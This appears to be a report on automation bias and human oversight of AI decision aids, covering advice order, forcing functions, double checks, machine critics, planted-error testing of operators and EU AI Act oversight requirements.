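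Recording a judgement first doesn't protect the operator once the advice appears. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the last one wrongly. In the last case, 66 per cent of people who had not yet seen the assessment judged correctly, compared with 37 per cent of those who had. When the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, only 43 per cent of their answers were right. The other group scored 34 per cent at the same step, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

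Only 25 of these 150 people ended up with the AI's wrong answer, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, although the statements pointed clearly one way. Showing the advice first also helped when the AI was right, as it usually does. In the two cases that the AI assessed correctly, 63 per cent of people who had seen the assessments got both right, against 35 per cent of those who had not.

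The order of work affects doctors too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study from August 2026 in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI tool. The physicians mostly resisted wrong advice, but they deferred to the tool more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if it came with a written explanation.

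When most of the advice is good, showing it first can be the better choice. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing the AI's opinion. The 3-point difference between 85 and 82 could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher, which is less likely to be chance. The trial did not separate cases where the AI was wrong, so it mainly measures the benefit of good advice.

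These physicians revised their answers far more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. After the second opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. One reason may be that the AI listed where the two opinions agreed and differed, and the procedure required the physician to decide whether to keep or change each answer. If an organisation wants operators to judge first, it probably also needs a step that makes them deal with disagreements. It could send unresolved disagreements to a colleague, since Fogliato's radiologists asked for second opinions about disagreements less often when they had committed to an answer first.

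Showing the AI's advice second seems to add a modest but uncertain amount of time. The radiologists took about the same time in either order, averaging 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray. Everett's physicians took 631 seconds per case with the AI first and 688 with it second, and the gap grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of older studies of lung scans, estimated that consulting AI after an unaided reading added 78 seconds, while using it during the reading saved 11. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and the second is based on only two studies.

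Some tasks do show a clear saving. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers who looked at the AI's marks first took 136 seconds per scan instead of 179. Inexperienced readers also found every aneurysm, up from 69 per cent without the aid, but the share of healthy patients they cleared fell from 81 to 66 per cent. (With so few patients, that fall could be chance.)

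### Advice on request and forced pauses

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with a simulated AI. In one, people had to click a button to see its advice. In another, they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message on the screen said that the AI was processing the image.

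The 199 US participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI advice and explanation at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
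| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers, a gain of 0.66 standard deviations. That share was still well below the 49 per cent people would have got right alone. Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between the three steps, so an organisation might as well start with the one its staff dislike least.

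Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is a reason not to choose a procedure by satisfaction survey.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the steps helped everyone equally. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 8 to 29 per cent at spotting the right ingredient, and people who enjoy it less improved from 9 to 26 per cent. The gap was wider for the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. The first group rose from 2 to 11 per cent and the second from 3 to 6 per cent, though the second group's change could be due to chance.

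In the first row of the table, accuracy over all questions barely changed, so if people did much better on wrong advice, they must have done worse on right advice. A rough calculation from the averages puts the fall at about 5 points, from 72 to 67 per cent. At these rates, a forcing step produces more right answers only if the aid is wrong more than about one time in five. If the aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the step is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least about 13 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That is plausible for a lethal prescription but much less so for a typing suggestion.

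Later tests of the answer-first version have shown weaker results. Fogliato's radiologists caught 4 percentage points more of the errors, and most of the advantage in Agudo's experiment disappeared when people saw the advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier work in which answering first reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, but experts who answered first also made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

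Another weakness of advice on request is that operators will ask for it when they feel unsure, but it may be most useful when they feel sure and are wrong. The prescribing students who missed half of the unsafe medicines without alerts presumably didn't know they had missed any. On the other hand, people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, and those who ask are ready to read it. Advice on request seems best suited to operators who are already good at the task and to aids that make recommendations, while an aid that warns of overlooked dangers has to interrupt.

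### Systems that question the operator

Several recent proposals try to keep the operator thinking after the advice has appeared. One, called evaluative AI, drops the recommendation. The operator considers possible answers, and the aid supplies the evidence for and against each. *From Evidence to Decision* presents this as an alternative to both advice first and judgement first, because the aid gives no verdict for the operator to agree with. This approach also removes the speed that leads many organisations to buy an aid.

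*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two milder tools. A reflection machine asks the operator questions about the decision. A defeater is a signal that the aid may be wrong in this case, which obliges the operator to look at other evidence. For example, if an aid classifies a lung nodule as harmless, a reflection machine might ask which features support that classification, while a defeater might be a warning that the nodule has irregular edges and the patient is a heavy smoker.

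The defeater looks more useful for subtle errors because it gives the operator a fact to check. A question such as "Are you sure?" gives no information, and operators will soon click through it if it follows every output. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend these tools for tasks without severe time pressure, though their argument is largely philosophical.

A system that argues against its own advice can also argue against good advice. In Jones's experiments, conversations with a language model led many students to give up correct answers. An aid that objects fluently to every recommendation could likewise lead operators to reject correct advice, so a trial has to count how often that happens as well as how many errors they catch. It would be safer to show only objections based on something in the record.

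### Accountability, workload and time limits

Jovchevski and colleagues report a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored gauges with an automated aid while doing a manual tracking task. People who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who were accountable only for the tracking task or for nothing. An organisation can therefore help by holding operators accountable for the decisions that the aid could get wrong. A clinic that reviews its radiologists on scans per hour holds them accountable for speed instead.

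Many organisations also ask for reasons only when an operator departs from the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that disagreement then takes more effort than agreement, which makes the aid's output the default. If justifying an override takes a minute and accepting takes no time, an operator with a mild doubt will often accept. Asking operators to justify a random sample of acceptances as well would spread the effort more evenly.

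Paying people for right answers has a similar effect to holding them accountable. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports experiments from 2026, including one with 853 people who received AI advice whether they wanted it or not. The results suggest that payment made people more willing to override the advice and more accurate. It did not fully restore their willingness to say "I don't know", which the advice had reduced. An operator's screen should therefore probably include a "cannot tell" button beside "accept" and "reject", with somebody assigned to deal with those cases.

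Reducing workload does not necessarily improve checking. Interruptions and more complex cases had no measurable effect on the prescribing students, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as reading heart traces. But workload does limit how thorough checks can be. If an operator receives 300 drafts in a day and a proper comparison takes 2 minutes, the comparisons alone take 10 hours. The operator will skip some of them, whatever the written procedure requires, so it is better for the organisation to decide which ones.

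The order of work also matters when time is limited. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people decided under a time limit whether a patient needed a blood transfusion, and a recommendation appeared partway through. When it was wrong, 31 participants had already chosen the right answer, and only 2 of them switched to the wrong one. Of the 12 who had not yet answered, 6 got it right and 6 wrong. Those 12 may simply have found the case harder, but delaying the advice by some seconds could be a simple safeguard in urgent work. The drawback, as with the radiologists, is that people may also stick with their own wrong answers. When the recommendation was right, 15 people corrected a wrong answer after seeing it and 51 did not.

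### Two people, or one person and separate data

If one check is too weak, an organisation can add another. When two checks are independent and catch shares a and b of the errors, together they catch

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

In the illustration with 10,000 recommendations, one operator caught 26 per cent of the 160 subtle errors. Two independent operators would catch 1 − 0.74 × 0.74, or 45 per cent. Suppose the second check is instead an automated comparison with data the aid did not use, which catches half of the subtle errors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct recommendations. One operator plus this comparison would catch 63 per cent. These figures are invented, like the rest of the illustration.

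| Check | Subtle errors caught, out of 160 | Right recommendations challenged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 42 (26%) | 490 | 1.0 |
| Two independent operators | 72 (45%) | 956 | 1.2 |
| One operator and the comparison | 101 (63%) | 676 | 1.8 |

Adding a second operator nearly doubles the number of false challenges, so much of the gain comes from objecting more often. A single unaided operator who challenged as many correct recommendations as the pair would catch about 38 per cent of the subtle errors. The comparison does better because it brings in new information.

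Two people who read the same advice usually gain less than the table shows, because they find the same errors hard. Suppose each operator catches 48 per cent of one half of the subtle errors and 4 per cent of the other half, which still averages 26. Together they catch 40 per cent instead of 45, and nearly all the errors in the harder half get past both. (This is the covariance problem again, with a second person in place of the aid.)

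The two checkers may also influence each other. A checker who knows that a colleague has approved the output has less reason to search for errors, and so does a colleague who expects a second check. If each therefore catches only 14 per cent of errors, the pair catches 26 per cent, the same as one careful operator working alone, but with twice the staff.

Hospital medication checks suggest that this danger is real. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these. Nurses did one nearly every time, but only 36 of the checks were independent. In 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could sway the second, for instance by reading out the dose. Where double checks were mandatory, they found no clear link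 between double-checking and fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

This was an observational study, and 36 independent checks are too few to show how well independent checking can work. The interval is also consistent with a moderate benefit. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, perhaps because they did so when something seemed odd. Still, a hospital that audited only whether two nurses signed would have seen good results and missed how few of the checks were independent.

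Kry, Glenn and colleagues (2019), in *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, examined 339 test radiotherapy treatments that hospitals had delivered to a dummy patient. The hospitals had checked the plans with their own measurements. An outside body then recalculated the doses with its own models of the treatment machines. By the usual clinical thresholds, the recalculation was 12 times as sensitive to unacceptable treatments as the hospitals' measurements.

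It can also matter who checks first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports an experiment in which a radiologist reviewed a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. The odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The readers may have been less willing to contradict a colleague, or the AI's mistakes may have been easier to see. However, putting the AI first did not improve the overall result. At the cancer rates of ordinary screening, it would have raised the share of women recalled from 16.8 to 20.8 per cent.

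### Machine critics

A machine critic is a model that reads an output and lists suspected faults for a person to judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people without them, including flaws that human writers had planted to mislead. But the models could sometimes identify the worse of two summaries when they could not state what was wrong with it, so the absence of listed faults is weak evidence that an output is sound.

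McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for computer code. They had people insert bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug, then trained a critic to find such bugs. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. On naturally occurring errors, judges preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, which is a good reason to leave the final judgement to a person.

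False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. One of the AI checkers that Park and colleagues tested in 2025 caught 79 per cent of left-out steps and flagged 20 per cent of sound reasoning. If a critic did equally well on the 10,000 recommendations, it would flag 126 of the 160 subtle errors and 1,960 correct recommendations, so about one flag in 17 would be right. That is still better than checking all the recommendations, where about one in 60 contains a subtle error. Whether the operator benefits depends on how quickly they can dismiss the 16 false alarms. A flag that reads "The dose assumes 24 kg, but last month's weight was 20 kg" takes seconds to check, while "the reasoning may be incomplete" forces the operator to recheck the whole recommendation.

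A critic helps least when it shares the author's weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the critic from another supplier may help less than it appears to. Operators may then be reassured by the critic's agreement, as people were by the matching verdicts in the used-car experiment.

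The critic can also repeat the mistakes of the person it is supposed to check. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but both arrived in the same message. The transcripts suggested that the AI often didn't follow this order, and that its "independent" opinion was biased towards the physician's answers. It is more reliable to send the model the case alone, save its answer, and only then show it the physician's.

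## Testing a check with planted errors

Everyday records can't show how well a check works, because they usually don't include the errors that nobody noticed. When testers plant errors, they know which outputs are wrong and can count how many the check misses as well as how many it catches.

### The procedure

The test starts from the list of wrong outputs the team has already graded and needs errors of all three grades. Past errors by the same aid are best, because invented ones tend to be the kind the team finds easy to imagine.

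Planted errors have to look like real ones in everything the operator can see. If the aid normally prints a confidence score and an explanation, the planted output needs both, as the aid would have produced them. Often the simplest method is to copy a real case, change one input and run the aid on the copy. For example, to plant a dose based on a wrong weight, the team changes the patient's weight from 20 kg to 24 kg in the copy and keeps the aid's output. If someone instead types the wrong dose into the draft by hand, they may leave the correct weight beside it, which makes a hard error easy to notice.

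The planted errors also have to be about as rare as real ones, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. If an aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the organisation could plant errors in another 0.5 per cent of its outputs. Five operators who each check 300 drafts a day would together see 150 planted errors in 20 working days. Operators should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when or which ones.

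For each planted error, the team records whether the operator challenged it and on what grounds, because an operator who corrects the spelling in a draft but approves the wrong dose has not caught the error. The team also needs the false-challenge rate for the same period to calculate d′. An operator who challenges an output with no planted error may have found a real one, so somebody has to review those challenges, or a random sample of them.

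No planted error may reach a patient or customer. One safeguard is to give every planted output a hidden mark and have the software that sends prescriptions or letters block anything with that mark. After the operator submits a decision, the correct output replaces the planted one and the operator handles the case again. The team should first test this block with harmless outputs. It must also keep planted outputs out of the permanent records and any data the developer uses to retrain the aid.

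### Reporting results by grade

Suppose the 200 errors in the illustration with 10,000 recommendations fall into the three grades as follows. This split is invented and keeps the total at 78 errors caught.

| Grade | Real errors | Catch rate | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the output | 40 | 91% | 36 |
| Visible on comparison | 100 | 36% | 36 |
| Visible on redoing the work | 60 | 10% | 6 |
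| All | 200 | 39% | 78 |

A team that plants 100 errors from the top row will record about 91 catches and can truthfully report a catch rate of 91 per cent, even though the operators miss three in five of the real errors. A team may choose coarse errors in good faith, because they are the easiest to think of and the least likely to cause arguments about whether they are errors.

If the team plants equal numbers from each grade and pools the results, it gets 46 per cent, which is closer but still too high. It would get a better estimate by calculating a rate for each grade and weighting it by that grade's share of real errors, which gives 0.2 × 91 + 0.5 × 36 + 0.3 × 10, or about 39 per cent.

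The weights are estimates too. A team that relied on complaints might believe that half the real errors were coarse, 40 per cent were visible on comparison and 10 per cent were hidden. The same test results would then give an overall catch rate of 61 per cent. A report should therefore include the catch rate for each grade, so that readers can apply other weights.

### How many errors to plant

If operators catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. That interval is the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a proportion p measured on n errors, a standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, is

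(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Even if operators catch all 30 planted errors in a test, their true miss rate could be nearly 10 per cent. Operators who miss 9.5 per cent of errors have a 5 per cent chance of catching 30 out of 30, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. In general, if operators catch all n errors, their miss rate could be as high as roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Errors planted | 95% interval if operators catch half | Highest plausible miss rate if they catch all |
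|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30–70% | 14% |
| 50 | 37–63% | 6% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 3% |
| 200 | 43–57% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 45–55% | 0.7% |

These numbers apply to each grade separately. With 50 errors from each of the three grades, the weighted catch rate in the illustration would be 39 per cent, give or take about 7 points.

Comparing two displays or procedures can take many more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the catch rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs roughly

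7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

planted errors. A display that raises the catch rate from 26 to 64 per cent shows up with about 25 errors in each group. A more modest rise, from 26 to 36 per cent, takes about 330. Small tests are therefore good enough to find large improvements, but a small test that finds no difference proves very little.

Both formulas assume that every result is independent, but results from the same operator usually aren't. If five operators each see 20 planted errors, and each operator's results have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the 100 results give as much information as 100 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 34, independent ones. Spreading the errors over as many operators as possible is therefore better.

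### Threat Image Projection

Airports have long tested baggage screeners in this way. In Threat Image Projection (TIP), software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report the item are told at once that it was fictional, and they then check the bag again without it. They are also told if they miss it. Because the planted threat is only an image, nobody has to remove a dangerous item from the bag afterward.

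The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends TIP to keep people attentive when they oversee systems that rarely fail. It also suggests "awareness checkpoints", which include simulated anomalies and quick questions about a scenario. The EDPS says that TIP's unpredictable timing prevents complacency and its personal feedback improves learning, but gives no detection rates to support this.

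The laboratory experiment by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that the mechanism is plausible. Scattered trials with known targets helped people miss fewer rare targets, though mostly of the kind they had practised on. It is much harder to show that TIP helps screeners find real bombs, because hardly any pass through. Airports can send testers through with dummy weapons in their luggage, which also tests whether the bag search finds what the screener saw.

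TIP has other limits. Screeners may come to recognise the pictures if the collection is small, or notice that an item looks pasted in. The collection can include only threats that somebody has thought of. Scores for individuals also take a long time to become reliable. For example, a hypothetical screener who reports 48 of 60 fictional threats in a month has a detection rate of 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 68 to 88 per cent. If a supervisor ranked screeners on such monthly scores, the order would depend mostly on chance.

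Searching a bag for a threat also differs from checking a finished answer, so TIP's detection rates are weak evidence of how often operators catch wrong recommendations. TIP does show that an organisation can plant errors in live work for years.

### Training with failures

Operators can also experience an aid's failures before they use it for real work. Researchers in Berlin tested this with the simulated spacecraft life-support system. Students who had experienced silent failures in training were much less likely to miss the next one.

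Bahner and colleagues found that the training also led students to check more readings before a fault occurred. Those who had met silent failures looked up about 19 a minute, compared with 14 for the others. But both groups looked up about 60 per cent of the readings needed to verify one of the aid's diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that had the opposite result. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked no harder for faults when the alarm was silent. People seem to learn which function of an aid is unreliable without becoming warier of the aid as a whole, so training has to include a failure of each main function.

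The benefit can be large when the later failure is of the same kind. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported on 88 engineering students who worked with a similar aid. Half got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all got one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct ones. Of the 44 who had already seen the aid fail, 2 (4.5 per cent) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 (20.4 per cent) of the 44 who had not.

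The early failure reduced students' trust in the aid, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore it. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. Among those who worked through all 20, students with an early failure looked up an average of 97 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 92 per cent for those without one.

Students who checked more readings did not always notice the error. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway and could not give a clear reason.

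These results need some caution because only 11 of the 88 students made the error, and the experiments tested the effect within hours of the failure, so they don't show whether it lasts for months. Even on this one task, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21 to 75 per cent in the earlier Berlin studies, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is too strong if "prevent" means "reduce", but it is a fair warning against relying on training alone.

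EDPS recommends showing operators examples of system failures and cites research that such exposure can reduce automation bias. That research is the experiment with silent alarms, in which the trained students missed fewer faults but followed the wrong diagnosis as often as the others. An employer who read only the recommendation might train staff on one kind of failure and expect protection against all of them. A team can test whether the training protects against other kinds by leaving some errors out of it and planting them later to see whether operators catch them.

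### Objections and replies

Critics object that planting errors makes them seem more common than they are, so the test changes what it measures. If planting raises the share of wrong outputs from 2 to 2.5 per cent, there are 39 right outputs for every wrong one instead of 49. According to signal detection theory, an operator with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 who adjusted perfectly to this change would catch 34 per cent of subtle errors instead of 26, and would challenge 8 per cent of right outputs instead of 5.

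Real operators probably adjust less than that, but the objection is sound. The team can keep the planting rate low and check whether operators who get planted errors make more false challenges than those who don't. If they do, the measured catch rate is probably higher than the rate in normal work. An organisation that likes the extra suspicion can keep planting errors indefinitely, as airports do, if it accepts the extra false challenges. If it stops after a month, it can't assume that the catch rate will stay the same.

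Immediate feedback on planted errors helps people learn, but it also changes their behaviour during the test. A team should therefore give results immediately if it mainly wants to train people, but hold them back until the end if it mainly wants a measurement.

Planted errors can also reduce operators' trust in the aid and in their employer. Operators who have caught several planted errors may start to reject good advice, which is one more reason to count false challenges. They may also feel that their employer is trying to trap them. It helps to announce the programme in advance, report results by team and not discipline operators for single misses. EDPS warns against making the operator a scapegoat, and suggests that investigators of a missed alert should ask why the system produced so many alerts and whether the procedures were good enough. If most operators miss the same planted error,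 the cause is more likely to be the display than a lack of diligence.

In medicine the objections are more serious. A planted error could reach a patient if the block fails, and even a harmless one takes a doctor's attention away from real patients, who haven't agreed to the test. A hospital can avoid most of the danger by using fictional patients or copies of old cases in a separate session, and by keeping planted errors out of urgent work. If it plants errors in live work, an ethics committee should approve the plan and someone should have the authority to stop it at any time.

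A separate session is less realistic than normal work. Doctors who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual, or may care less because no patient depends on the answer, so the measured detection rate could be too high or too low. Even so, if nearly everyone in the session misses a particular lethal error, the hospital learns about the problem before a patient is involved.

### Measures of reliance

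Many studies of decision aids report measures other than the catch rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported how often the final decision was right. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which is how often people agree with the AI, and eight reported the switch fraction, which is how often they change their answer after seeing its advice. Neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was correct.

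EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have been obeying blindly, but the agreement figure alone can't establish that. If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, an officer who rejects exactly the wrong recommendations will agree with it in 95 per cent of cases. An officer who rejects 5 per cent of recommendations at random will agree with it just as often, but will catch only about 5 per cent of the errors.

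In these experiments, over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, or 100 per cent minus the catch rate. Under-reliance is the share of correct advice that they reject. Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, so at least five measured only the first. The table shows why both are necessary by comparing two invented training courses for an operator whose aid is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

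| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 44% | 44% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| Agreement with the aid | 93% | 76% | 92% |
| Outputs judged correctly | 88% | 78% | 93% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Over-reliance falls by the same amount after both courses, even though course A has only made the operator more suspicious and course B has taught them to tell wrong advice from right. The agreement fraction hardly changes after course B, so an auditor who looked only at agreement would probably conclude that the better course had failed. Accuracy ranks the courses correctly here, but an operator who accepted everything would score 90 per cent, more than this operator scored before training.

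Newer studies often use two measures based on the person's initial answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's is wrong. Someone who always switches scores 100 per cent on the first measure and 0 on the second, someone who never switches scores the reverse, and someone who tosses a coin scores 50 on both. High scores on both show that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, whereas general distrust raises self-reliance and lowers AI reliance.

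This pair has two drawbacks for testing a check. It leaves out cases where the operator and the aid start with the same wrong answer, which are the errors most likely to get through. It also requires operators to answer before seeing the advice, which changes the procedure being tested if they normally see the advice from the start. For most workplaces, the catch rate by grade and the false-challenge rate are simpler and closer to how operators work.

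Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for any of these. The students in the study by Reichenbach and colleagues regained their trust in the aid but still checked it closely. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also treat overreliance as a behavior, separate from how people feel about a system. They add that a language model's answer can be partly right or a matter of opinion. A team testing drafted text therefore has to decide beforehand which claim in each draft is the planted error and what counts as catching it.

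### Claims of effective oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

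The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Knowing that an aid can fail doesn't show that operators detect anomalies, since every student in the Berlin experiments had heard that the aid could fail. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues propose measuring whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs, how long this takes, and how the system performs with and without them. They also point out that legal criteria alone cannot determine how much oversight is enough. Someone has to decide how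 many missed errors are acceptable and justify that decision.

An organisation that claims effective oversight should at least be able to report a result like this invented one. Twelve pharmacists on normal shifts, using the current version of the aid, caught 46 of 50 planted errors that were visible in the draft (95 per cent interval 81 to 97 per cent), 18 of 50 that were visible on comparison (24 to 50 per cent) and 5 of 50 that could be found only by redoing the work (4 to 21 per cent). In total, they missed 81 of the 150 planted errors. They also challenged 5 per cent of correct drafts. The hospital should also report which errors on its list it didn't test and what it does about the kinds that the pharmacists missed.

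The test should also track what operators do after they challenge a recommendation. In the illustration, operators catch 78 errors but also challenge 490 correct recommendations. If they replace a tenth of those correct recommendations with wrong ones, they introduce 49 new errors, and the check removes only 29 errors overall.

The EDPS calls for standard measures of oversight and describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre that shows what such measures might reveal. The study included field experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some got recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

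## Finding faults in advice that is already in use

A test with planted errors shows how well operators catch the errors the team thought of, in the version of the aid tested. Afterwards, somebody may install an update, change a code in another database or start using the aid for new kinds of cases. Such changes can cause silent degradation, a fall in the aid's reliability that comes with no warning. Silent degradation lasted a day and a half on the Royal Majesty. It has lasted for years in hospitals and doctors' surgeries, even though doctors saw the advice every day.

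### Why operators don't notice

Suppose 50 doctors each get 40 recommendations a month from the same aid, and its error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent. If they catch 39 per cent of errors, as in the illustration with 10,000 recommendations, more than half of the doctors will notice no errors in the month after the change. Across the hospital, the number of errors caught rises from about 16 to 31 a month, but nobody sees that total unless someone collects the reports.

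A doctor who catches two errors in one month has little reason to suspect a fault. Even before the change, about two of the 50 doctors would have caught two or more in any given month.

Outcomes often come too late to help, and a single outcome may not show whether the advice was wrong. If a calculator puts a man's risk of a heart attack at 8 per cent and he has one, the score may still have been right, because 8 in every 100 men with that risk do.

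Operators' impressions of an aid may also depend on which errors it makes. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examined how well people estimate an aid's reliability, varying how much experience they have with it and how noticeable its errors are. It assessed both whether people's estimates match the aid's real reliability (calibration) and whether they rise and fall with it (sensitivity). For example, someone who always guesses 10 points too high is sensitive but badly calibrated.

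In the illustration, if the coarse errors doubled, operators would catch 36 more and miss 4 more. If the subtle errors doubled, they would catch 42 more and miss 118 more. Operators would have about the same impression of both faults, although the second would add about 30 times as many missed errors.

### How large a fall people report

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, each person first got used to an aid that was right 75 or 90 per cent of the time. They then checked another 100 of its outputs, during which its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. They were to press a "Failure" button as soon as they thought the aid had become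 less reliable.

The table shows results after 100 outputs. The percentages come from the fitted model and apply to a typical participant.

| | Aid began at 75% | Aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a failure when nothing had changed | 31% | 9% |
| Reported a failure after a 5-point fall | 68% | 55% |
| Reported a failure after a 10-point fall | 91% | 94% |
| Fall needed for half to report a failure | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

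People were better at telling whether the more reliable aid had changed. For a 5-point fall, d′ is about 1.5 for the aid that began at 90 per cent and 1.0 for the one that began at 75. This makes sense, because a fall from 90 to 85 per cent increases the number of errors by half, while a fall from 75 to 70 increases it by only a fifth. But people also wanted more evidence before they reported a change in the more reliable aid, so the last row makes them look slower to notice one. Those whose aid began at 75 per cent reported far more failures that hadn't happened.

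Participants also differed greatly in how readily they reported a failure. According to the model, when an aid that began at 75 per cent had not changed, someone one standard deviation more suspicious than average would report a failure 75 per cent of the time, and someone one standard deviation less suspicious would do so 6 per cent of the time. An organisation that waits for staff to complain may therefore be relying on its few most suspicious people.

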